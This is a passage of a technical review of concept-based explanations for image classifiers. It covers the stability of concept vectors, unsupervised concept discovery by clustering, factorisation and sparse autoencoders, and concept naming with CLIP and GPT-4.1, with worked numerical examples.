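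Concept labels can sometimes be extracted from existing text. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to compute concept vectors and includes a test on chest x-rays. A program extracted the concepts from the radiologists' written reports, so nobody had to annotate the images. The resulting vectors separated concept images from others with 72% accuracy, compared with 82% to 95% for everyday concepts from Broden. The accuracy may be lower because the extracted labels contain errors or because x-ray findings are harder to separate.

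### Random images are free, but they only help so much

To learn a concept vector, an analyst needs labels only for the images that show the concept. The random images they are compared with need no labels, so the analyst can use as many as the computer can handle. To study the effect of using more random images, Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept images fixed, repeatedly drew $N$ random images, and measured the variance of the resulting vectors, summed over all their components.

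They proved that this variance falls as $1/N$ when the number of random images, $N$, is large, and confirmed the trend in experiments with 10 to 300 random images. The variance of any single image's sensitivity $S(x)$ falls at the same rate.

The result concerns only one source of variation. The simplest concept vector is the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the random images. If an analyst drew both sets afresh each time, with $n$ concept images, the variance would be

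$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{V_c}{n} + \frac{V_r}{N}$$

where $V_c$ and $V_r$ are the variances of the activations within the two groups. Wenkmann and Garreau's main result is about the second term. Suppose both variances are 1 and there are 50 concept images. With 50 random images the total is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. With 5,000 it is 0.02 + 0.0002 = 0.0202. A hundred times more random images only halve the variance, and no number of them can bring it below 0.02.

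Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often falls at first as $N$ grows and then levels off, even while the vector keeps getting steadier. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a tiny change in the vector can flip a borderline image. Such images can also flip together, because they all depend on the same vector. If 10 of 100 zebra photographs are borderline and flip the same way, the score changes by 0.10. If an image's sensitivity is small but not zero, its sign should settle once $N$ is large enough, but a few hundred random images may be too few.

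Their remedy is to split the random images into several runs and average the scores, because the variance of an average of independent runs is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For one layer of a ResNet-50 network, they fitted the score's variance with the curve $0.0396/N + 0.00134$, where $N$ is the number of random images per run. If the curve also holds for larger $N$, a single run with 2,000 random images has a variance of 0.00136, or a standard deviation of 0.037. Splitting the same 2,000 images into forty runs of 50 gives each run a variance of 0.00213, but the average of the runs has a standard deviation of 0.007, about a fifth as large as that of the single run.

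Averaging removes only the scatter, so even smaller runs can give a misleading average, although they would look better on the curve. A vector learned from very few random images is noisy, so its signs are closer to random and the average score probably drifts towards 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs of modest size. For people who need the vector itself, for example to remove a bias from a network, one large set of random images and the difference of means is a better choice. *FastCAV* uses essentially this method and reports that it was on average 46 times faster than training the usual classifier.

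### How many concept images are enough

An analyst cannot use the $1/N$ result to decide how many images of stripes to collect. Wenkmann and Garreau varied that number in an additional experiment. With more concept images, the vectors and the sensitivities were more stable, while the TCAV score was again less predictable. Wenkmann and Garreau give no minimum, and they warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

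*FastCAV* recommends at least 60 examples per concept. In tests on three networks, the vectors' accuracy at separating concept images from random ones stayed high when there were more than 60 examples. But the number of random images grew along with the number of concept images, so the experiment cannot show which increase made the difference.

*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) compares 10, 20 and 50 examples per concept. The average importance scores were 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115, with uncertainties of about 0.02 and no clear trend. The choice had a larger effect on the number of usable concepts, which was 82 with a minimum of 10 examples, 63 with 20 and 43 with 50. The study settled on 20 examples per concept.

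Other projects have used a fixed number of labelled images. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), a method for extracting concepts from a trained network, used 15 labelled photographs per bird species, or 3,000 for 200 species. For dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes, 100 images in total worked well. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) usually uses 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it.

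These results suggest that 20 to 60 images are often enough for a usable vector, at least for concepts that are easy to see. Using fewer than 20 looks risky, because when Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations did worse than a single unit, the concept usually had at most 20 positive training images. But none of the experiments tested whether the vector represents the concept it is named after. If all 60 photographs of stripes show zebras and tigers, adding 60 more photographs of those animals would make the vector vary less, but replacing half of the original 60 with striped shirts and awnings would make it represent "striped" better.

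### The same network explained with different images

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of images matters by explaining the same network twice, once with labelled images from ADE20K and once with labelled images from Pascal. The network sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Both image collections are part of Broden.

In one test, Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label the same units with ADE20K and with Pascal. Of the 123 units that received a label from both collections, 60 received very different ones (the paper's appendix counts 69). One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE20K and a "horse" detector using Pascal. Few of these differences seem to come from units that respond to several things, since only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their labels.

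Concept vectors also differed between the two collections. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both, the average cosine similarity between the ADE20K vector and the Pascal vector was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. In the layer used, which has 512 activations, two random directions have an average similarity of 0 and typically differ from that by about 0.04. The vectors for "ceiling" had a similarity of 0.267, and those for "rock" had −0.024. The vectors still detected their concepts well within their own collections, with an average area under the curve of 92.0% in ADE20K and 88.1% in Pascal.

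Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the network's answers from the concept labels of each image and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. The photographs in the two datasets differ a great deal. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, whereas ADE20K's show whole rooms.

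The low similarity between vectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because concept vectors can differ a lot even when they come from the same concept images. *FastCAV* reports the average cosine similarity between vectors when only the random images change. With the usual classifier, it was 0.34 for one network and 0.40 for another. With the difference of means, it was about 0.8 for both. These experiments used different layers and far fewer images than Ramaswamy and colleagues did, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that a low similarity can come partly from how the vector is computed. In a layer with hundreds of activations, quite different directions can separate the same two groups of images. A more direct test would use the "ceiling" vector learned from ADE20K to find ceilings in Pascal. If it worked, the two vectors would detect the same concept despite their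 low similarity, though they could still give different TCAV scores, because those depend on the direction.

The results for units and classes do not have this weakness, and they support Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to use labelled images that resemble the network's training images. The researchers also describe a way to check the resemblance without concept labels. They retrained only the last layer of the scene network, on images from the labelled collection, to reproduce the network's original answers. The retrained layer reproduced them for 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images. The researchers regard these figures as upper bounds on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation based on each collection could capture, because the retrained layer could use all of the network's features, not just a list of concepts. For a bird classifier and the CUB test images, the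 figure was 89.3%.

Later researchers accept that the vectors depend on the images and study other causes of instability. Wenkmann and Garreau cite this dependence alongside their own finding about random images. Nicolson and colleagues avoided the problem in their artificial Elements dataset by generating the concept images. Each image for "red" contains four red objects with random shapes and textures, so redness is the only thing the images reliably share. This isn't possible with photographs of bedrooms. A collection that resembles the training images may also repeat their accidental associations, such as the one between lipstick and other facial features.

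### Can a concept explain a class that is easier to learn?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also used average precision to compare how hard concepts and classes are to learn. A classifier ranks all images by how strongly it detects a concept, and average precision is high if the images that show the concept come first. Rare concepts get lower values than common ones, so the researchers normalised the measure as if every concept and class appeared in 1 image in 365 for Broden and scenes, and 1 in 200 for birds. Guessing would then score about 0.3% and 0.5% respectively.

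| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

They then examined the explanations that Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which splits a class's weights into concept vectors, gave for ten scene classes. For every class, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. All five were harder for "kitchen", while three of the five were easier for "water park", including "roller coaster" and "hot tub".

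These numbers suggest an argument against many concept-based explanations:

1. A network that recognises a class by means of a concept must be able to detect the concept.
2. It cannot recognise the class more reliably than it detects the concept.
3. Many concepts in explanations are harder to detect than the class they explain.
4. So the network does not recognise those classes by means of those concepts.

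Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

Requiring the network to detect the concept is reasonable, but rough detection may be enough. For example, a network could use "white rounded object near the floor" as evidence for a bathroom. Such an object would often be a toilet, so "toilet" would be a fair though imprecise name for what the network detects.

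A class can be easier to recognize than any of its concepts when several concepts contribute to it. Suppose a network detects five concepts, each correctly in 70% of images, and makes its mistakes independently. If it chooses the class by majority vote, it is right in 84% of images. Real mistakes are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but there could still be one.

In the bird results, for example, the 65.9% score for species comes from a concept bottleneck model, which computes the species only from its predictions of the same 112 attributes. Yet according to the table, species are much easier to predict than the attributes. The leakage described earlier may be part of the reason. Either way, the model still used the values named after concepts on which it scored low.

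Another objection is that the concept scores come from features of a different network, trained on ImageNet, a general collection of object photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used features from a network trained on scenes instead, which answers the objection for scenes but not for birds.

Treating every concept as equally rare also makes common concepts look less useful than they are. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of images, and a detector finds 80% of those images and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. In 1,000 images it finds 80 real cases and raises 45 false alarms, so 64% of its detections are right. If the concept appeared in only 1 of 365 images, only 4% of its detections would be right. When a network uses "sky" as weak evidence for an outdoor scene, the detector's usefulness depends on how often sky really occurs. The normalised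 score is still suitable for comparing concepts with one another.

The argument therefore does not refute an explanation just because a concept scores lower than its class. But if linear classifiers can barely detect a concept above chance, it is hard to see how the network's output could depend on it. Anyone who publishes a concept-based explanation could check for this by reporting how well each concept can be detected in the network's activations when it appears at its natural frequency. They would already have the labels, because the explanation required them.

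## Concepts found in a network without labels

Labelled examples can only test for concepts that someone chose in advance. Other methods define a concept as a pattern that recurs in the network's activations. An algorithm collects the activations for pieces of many images, looks for recurring groups or directions among them, and displays the image pieces behind each one. Nobody has to gather pictures of stripes or outline beaks beforehand, but a recurring pattern may not match anything people have a word for.

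### Clustering pieces of images

The best-known method of this kind is ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, tested on 100 classes of ImageNet. It explains one class at a time:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments tend to contain objects and the fine ones textures.
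2. Resize every segment to the network's input size, fill the rest of the frame with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats until nothing changes. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre.
4. Drop clusters that come from too few images or have too few segments.
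5. Use the segments in each remaining cluster as the example images for TCAV, and rank the clusters by their scores.

Step 4 removes clusters that form by coincidence. A photograph of one police van parked on a lawn can supply dozens of similar grass segments, which form a cluster although grass has little to do with police vans. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of the class, so its cluster stays, and TCAV then tests whether it matters. In this case asphalt did not matter, but the tyres and the police logo did.

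For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. An analyst choosing concepts by hand would surely have tested the ball, but might not have thought of jerseys.

ACE discards most of its segments. Fifty images with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments, and at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them remain after step 3. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, object that ACE gives no way to measure how much information is lost, because one cannot recover the network's prediction from the clusters. *CRAFT* adds that the grey filling can bias the activations and that a segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows two things.

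### Splitting activations into a sum of concepts

Factorisation deals with several of these problems. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, run whole images through a network and stack the feature vectors from all positions in all images into one matrix $A$. Each row of $A$ describes one patch of one image. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

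$$A \approx UW, \qquad \min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \lVert A - UW \rVert^2$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, written as a vector of activations. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one patch. An analyst chooses the number of concepts, $k$, in advance. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so a patch is a sum of concepts that cannot cancel one another. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older way to compress data, allows cancelling, which makes its components hard to interpret. The ban on negative numbers suits networks that set negative activations to zero, since $A$ then has no negative entries either.

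Suppose a layer has three feature maps, and four patches from bird photographs give

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 3 & 1\\ 2 & 3 & 2\\ 4 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Someone looking at the patches might name the first concept "beak" and the second "twig". The third patch contains one unit of each concept, and the fourth has a high value for "beak". With two clusters, k-means would group the third patch with the twig and would not record that it also contains a beak.

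Collins and colleagues found that using more concepts divided images into finer parts. In a set of photographs of a gymnast, one concept covered most of her body. Two concepts separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. Some sets had as few as five pictures. The method also worked for pyramids and the Taj Mahal, although the network was trained on ImageNet, which has no classes for them.

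Zhang and colleagues turned factorisation into an explanation of a class with their method ICE. They apply it to the last feature maps before the simple head described earlier. If $\bar{u}_j$ is the average amount of concept $j$ in an image, $W_j$ is the concept's vector, $w_c$ holds the class weights, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of whatever $UW$ fails to reproduce, then the class score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j \bar{u}_j\,(W_j \cdot w_c) + \bar{e} \cdot w_c$$

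The importance of concept $j$ is $W_j \cdot w_c$, which is the same for every image. If the class weights in the example are (3, 1, −1), "beak" has an importance of 6 − 1 = 5 and "twig" has an importance of 3 − 1 = 2. If the four patches make up one image, they contain on average 1 unit of beak and 0.5 of twig, so the score is 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 before adding $b_c$.

The factorisation can also turn concepts back into activations, so one can feed these rebuilt activations to the rest of the network and count how often the answer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA did best and clustering did worst. Non-negative factorisation was close behind PCA, though the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to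 5%. They suggest that where a correct explanation is essential, one could accept this loss and use the rebuilt version as the classifier, since the explanation describes that version exactly.

### When every beak comes with a twig

Now suppose that all the photographs come from nesting season and every bird is carrying a twig. No patch shows a beak alone, so only the second and third rows of $A$ remain. Two factorisations reproduce them perfectly:

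$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 1\\ 2 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 2\\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the right, the first concept is "beak with twig". Its importance is 6 + 3 − 2 = 7, compared with 5 for "beak". A person looking at its patches would probably still call it "beak" and so credit the beak with two points that come from the twig. The reconstruction error is zero in both versions, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

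In this simplified example, adding a single photograph of a beak without a twig would rule out the mixed version. The photograph's activations (2, 0, 1) equal "beak with twig" minus "twig", and the method does not allow subtraction. The choice of images therefore affects discovered concepts much as it affects labelled ones.

Patches that show only a beak are probably rare, because each position in a late layer depends on a large area of the image. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, a common network, each position depends on a square of 164 by 164 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, which is more than half of the image. When Collins and colleagues compared their concepts with the hand-drawn part masks of PASCAL-Part, one concept for birds matched the beak, eye, head,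 neck and torso taken together, with an IoU of 30%.

### How CRAFT scores and splits concepts

*CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) applies the same factorisation to different inputs. Each row of $A$ is the average activation for a rectangular image crop enlarged to the network's input size. Many networks are trained on crops, so the crops need no grey filling. They come from images that the network assigns to the class, including those it misclassifies, because correctly classified images alone would not reveal the reasons for its mistakes.

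*CRAFT* seems to overstate its criticism that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts. Collins and colleagues point out that shuffling the rows of $A$ does not affect the factorisation, because a patch's position is not part of the data. ICE could separate the two kinds of grass only if the network's feature vectors for them already differed.

To measure importance, the method multiplies the amount of each concept in a crop by a random number, rebuilds the activations and records the output $Y$. It repeats this many times. If $M_j$ is the random multiplier of concept $j$ and $M_{-j}$ stands for all the others, the importance of concept $j$ is its total Sobol index:

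$$S_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{-j}}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_j}(Y \mid M_{-j})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every concept except $j$ stays fixed. Suppose the multipliers are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 only if both of two concepts are present. The output's variance is 3/16. Switching the first concept changes the output only when the second is present, and the variance is then 1/4. The second is present half the time, so the average is 1/8 and the index is (1/8)/(3/16) = 2/3 for each concept. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes all of the concepts' joint effect.

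This solves TCAV's problem with boldly striped zebras, where the class score has levelled off. Random multipliers bring the stripes close enough to zero for the score to drop measurably. However, a variance has no sign, so a concept that counts strongly against a class gets as high an index as one that counts for it, and someone has to check which it is.

*CRAFT* also addresses the problem of concepts that merge in late layers. If a concept looks mixed, the method takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer to get sub-concepts. This makes concepts a little more uniform. In a test with volunteers, people without a background in machine learning spotted a crop from a different concept 67% of the time among crops of a sub-concept, compared with 61% among crops of an original concept. The gain for experts was not statistically significant.

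### Are the concepts enough?

A list of important concepts can still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues therefore define the completeness of a set of concepts. They reduce each image to its concept scores, which record how closely each patch matches each concept, and train a small network $g$ to turn those scores back into activations. The rest of the original network then predicts the class. With $a_r$ for the accuracy of random guessing, completeness is

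$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from concept scores} - a_r}{\text{accuracy of the network} - a_r}$$

If a network with ten classes is right 90% of the time, and is right 70% of the time using the concept scores alone, completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need to measure completeness with a network that outputs "yes" if an odd number of concepts is present. Suppose there are two concepts, each independently present in half of the images. Knowing one of them gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, so its completeness is 0. Knowing both gives a completeness of 1. TCAV might miss both, since neither concept pushes the output in a consistent direction. To divide the credit between concepts, they use Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages how much each concept adds to every possible group of the others. Here each concept would get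 0.5.

The paper's own discovery method searches for concept vectors that make $\eta$ high. It also rewards vectors that are close to actual image patches and differ from one another, so that a person might recognise them.

Learning $g$ takes time. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that $g$ need not be learned in the simplest case, where one concept is either present or absent and the network outputs "yes" or "no". Suppose the concept is present in half of the images, and the network outputs "yes" for 90% of those and 20% of the others. The best guess from the concept alone is "yes" when it is present and "no" when it is absent, which matches the network's output for 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of images.

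A high completeness score doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce the network's predictions. Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true labels, so a set of concepts could score 1 and still misclassify different images than the network does. Completeness also doesn't favour meaningful concepts. In the nesting photographs, "beak" plus "twig" carries exactly the same information as "beak with twig" plus "twig", because the amounts in one pair determine the amounts in the other. Even random directions would probably score well if there were enough of them to span most of the layer.

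### Better segments

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) returns to clustering segments, as ACE does, but replaces the superpixels with masks from the Segment Anything Model. Its method, HU-MCD, runs each segment through the network without filling the rest of the image with grey. Layers after the first ignore values that depend only on the hidden part of the image. HU-MCD then groups the segments into as many clusters as the average image has segments.

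In HU-MCD, a concept is a small set of directions that together describe one cluster. The method splits an image's feature vector into a piece for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers. Multiplying each piece and the remainder by the class weights gives contributions that add up to the class score, apart from the constant. Including the remainder guarantees this sum, so the informative figure is the concepts' share of it, which is 0.66 in the paper's illustration of the method.

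Grobrügge and colleagues tested the method on ten ImageNet classes, using 400 images of each to find the concepts. They asked 41 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class, and to say which concepts they could recognise:

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD (the method HU-MCD builds on) | 31.2% | 50.3% |

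Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored lower. The improvement is large, and Grobrügge and colleagues attribute much of it to the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on masks that people had annotated. In that sense, the method depends on labels that others had already made. One of its concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people hold the frogs when photographing them.

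### Keeping the network's predictions

A small error in rebuilt activations can change a network's output when a larger error does not. Suppose a feature vector is (10, 1), and the network outputs "rabbit" whenever the second number is above 0.5. Rebuilding the vector as (10, 0) changes the output with an error of only 1, while rebuilding it as (7, 1) leaves the output unchanged despite an error of 3. Ordinary factorisation still favours (10, 0) because it minimises the size of the error.

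Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for changed predictions:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p$ denotes the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and $q$ those it computes from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are equal. If there are two classes and the probability of one falls from 90% to 60% after rebuilding, the divergence is 0.23. The divergence also limits how much the predictions can change, because the absolute differences between $p$ and $q$, summed over all classes, cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

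Bhusal and colleagues compared the three factorisation methods with 25 concepts each, on images the networks classified correctly. The table gives the average divergence for two networks.

| Images | Network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
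| COCO (everyday scenes) | MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA (faces) | MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE should do best here, since it is the only one of the three methods that minimises this quantity, but it barely beats CRAFT on ImageNet with ResNet-34. The other methods' failures are more informative. The network had classified all the "train" images correctly, but it got only 40% of them right after CRAFT rebuilt their activations. An explanation based on those concepts therefore describes a network that misclassifies most images of trains.

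The penalty also changes which concepts rank highest. For faces with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on the face. They may be right, but the three methods found different sets of concepts, and a single example can't show which set is correct. The penalty doesn't help choose between the two factorisations of the nesting photographs either, because both rebuild the activations perfectly and so have zero divergence.

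The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, needs tuning for each dataset. Bhusal and colleagues used 0.00001 for ImageNet and COCO, and 100,000 for the face images. They did not test whether people understand the resulting concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of concepts, of which only a few are active at a time. For a feature vector $a$ it computes

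$$u = \max(0,\,Ea + d), \qquad \hat{a} = uW$$

where training sets $E$, $d$ and $W$ to minimise $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j$. (There are variants that limit the number of active concepts directly.) As in factorisation, the rows of $W$ are the concepts and $u$ gives their amounts, but $W$ may now contain negative numbers. There can also be many more concepts than feature maps, so one autoencoder can serve a whole dataset instead of a single class.

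The second term favours short descriptions, which do not always separate things the way people would. Researchers usually fix the length of each concept vector at 1, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by using tiny amounts of very long vectors. The patch (2, 3, 2) from the nesting photographs then takes 2.24 units of "beak" plus 3.16 units of "twig", or 5.40 in total. With "beak with twig" as a concept of its own, it takes 4.12, so the penalty is lower for the mixture. If the list has room for all three concepts, the solution with the lowest penalty can be to learn all three, and "beak" is then inactive whenever the bird holds a twig. An analyst who counted how often "beak" was active would underestimate the role of beaks.

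Training starts from random numbers, and the formula does not guarantee that two runs end with the same concepts. To compare runs, one can pair each concept from the first with the most similar one from the second and average the cosine similarities. If one run learns "beak" as (2, 0, 1) and the other learns "beak with twig" as (2, 3, 2), that pair has a similarity of 0.65, even if both autoencoders rebuild the activations equally well. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that the concepts are stable between runs. Factorisation has the same weakness in principle. *CRAFT* reports that its results varied little between runs, but warns that it cannot guarantee a unique solution.

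### The work that remains for people

All of these methods still need enough images to show the concepts separately. ACE used 50 images per class and HU-MCD used 400. CRAFT uses the images that the network assigns to a class, so they don't need labels.

Someone also has to choose the number of concepts, or a rule for setting it. ACE, CRAFT and FACE all use 25. Bhusal and colleagues found that their scores improved sharply up to about 25 concepts and little after that. Collins and colleagues got the best match with labelled parts at 3 to 5 concepts, but that result depends partly on how the parts were labelled. With three concepts for motorbikes, two were the top and bottom of a wheel, which annotators had not labelled separately.

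ACE produced a similar split for one class, with separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all of which had high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or they should be merged into one concept, "ocean". The choice can change how concepts rank by their average contribution to the class score. Suppose the ocean adds 6 points to the score in every photograph, and a ship's hull adds 3. If each surface appears in a third of the photographs, each adds 2 points on average, so the hull ranks above all three. If the clusters are merged, the ocean ranks first.

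Someone then has to look at each concept and name it. With factorisation, each name applies to every image in the set, so a person needs to look at only a few. Collins and colleagues named three concepts for cows and three for horses after looking at five of about 140 images. After some edge clean-up, the masks for cow heads had an IoU of 45%, compared with 42% for a method trained on part labels. For horse heads, the figures were 31% and 47%.

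The names of concepts found without labels are less certain than those of labelled concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. Even with the best method in the HU-MCD study, people could not recognise about a third of the concepts.

Naming concepts can also take longer than labelling did. Participants in that study worked through 15 questions with five concepts each in about 30 minutes, or 24 seconds per concept. At that rate, naming 25 concepts for each of 200 bird species, 5,000 in all, would take one person about 33 hours. Having three people name them all, as a check on one another, would take 100 hours in total. By the earlier estimates, part masks for the same birds would take about 1,040 hours, but confirming concept tags only about four. Much of the naming would be repetitive,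 because "wing" presumably appears in most of the 200 lists. It would have to be named in each of them before anyone could count how many species the network recognises by their wings. *CRAFT* suggests using an image-captioning model to name the concepts.

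## Naming concepts with vision-language models instead of annotators

An image-captioning program that recognises wings could name them in the concept lists of all 200 bird species, which would spare people most of the repetition. Vision-language models such as this one learn from images and text together, and can describe an image or score how well words fit it. In a global explanation, they can propose a vocabulary, decide whether a concept is present in an image, and name a direction or cluster that another method has found. A poor vocabulary omits what the classifier relies on. Wrong decisions about presence distort the counts, and a wrong name misdescribes a concept even if the counts are right.

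### Methods built on CLIP

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned images moved each image's vector closer to its caption's vector. The cosine similarity between a photograph's vector and the vector for "a photo of a beak" is therefore a rough score for whether the photograph shows a beak.

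Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses these scores to name individual units. For every image in a large set, it records the unit's activation and CLIP's score for each word on a list. It then names the unit with the word whose scores best match the activations, so nobody has to draw the masks that Network Dissection needs. For label-free concept bottleneck models, also from 2023, a language model first lists concepts for each class. Training then makes each value in the bottleneck follow CLIP's scores for one of those concepts.

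Both the concept names and CLIP's scores can be poor. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models proposed "warm to the touch" and "medical report" as concepts for photographs of skin lesions. The paper also tests DN-CBM, a 2024 method that names directions with the nearest word in CLIP. DN-CBM's top five concepts for a photograph of a great grey shrike included "kramer" and "flea". Instead of CLIP, several recent methods score concepts with a multimodal language model, which can answer questions about images, or with a program that draws a mask wherever it finds the concept.

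### Naming what the classifier has learned

De Santis and colleagues take the concepts from the classifier's own activations and use a multimodal language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for the naming and labelling:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations and drop concepts that are almost never active.
2. For each concept, give GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the responsible region highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the inactive images are random and half resemble the active ones. GPT-4.1 returns a short name, which must not be the name of a class.
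3. Merge concepts whose names mean nearly the same.
4. Select up to 1,000 images per concept, half active and half inactive, and arrange them in grids of five by five. GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in each image, with the 25 most strongly activating images as a reference.
5. Train a concept bottleneck on these labels, and then a linear classifier that uses few concepts per class.

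Labelling cost about 14 cents per concept and naming about 2 cents, so the 278 bird concepts cost roughly 44 dollars. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) gives a price of 1.2 cents per image label from a crowd worker. At that price, 1,000 labels cost 12 dollars, about 86 times as much as with GPT-4.1.

To compare bottlenecks fairly, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts account for 95% of a class score, summing the absolute values of the contributions. For one shrike photograph, the largest contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for a light grey body with black wings. If the remaining concepts contributed nothing, the total is 8.52. The top three make up 94% of it and the top four 97%, so the count is four. The table gives class accuracy when this count averages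 five.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| New bottleneck, GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| New bottleneck, InternVL3.5 (open model) | 71.4% | 67.3% | 56.8% |

High accuracy does not prove that the concept labels are right. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and reran the labelling, both for the new bottleneck and for VLG-CBM, an earlier method that looks for each concept only in images of the classes it was proposed for. VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy on birds with only one or two random phrases per prediction. If a program marks "bird pizza" only in photographs of shrikes, the phrase is another label for shrikes. In the new bottleneck, real names gave higher accuracy than random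 ones with three to five concepts per prediction, but about the same accuracy with ten or more.

### Starting from the words

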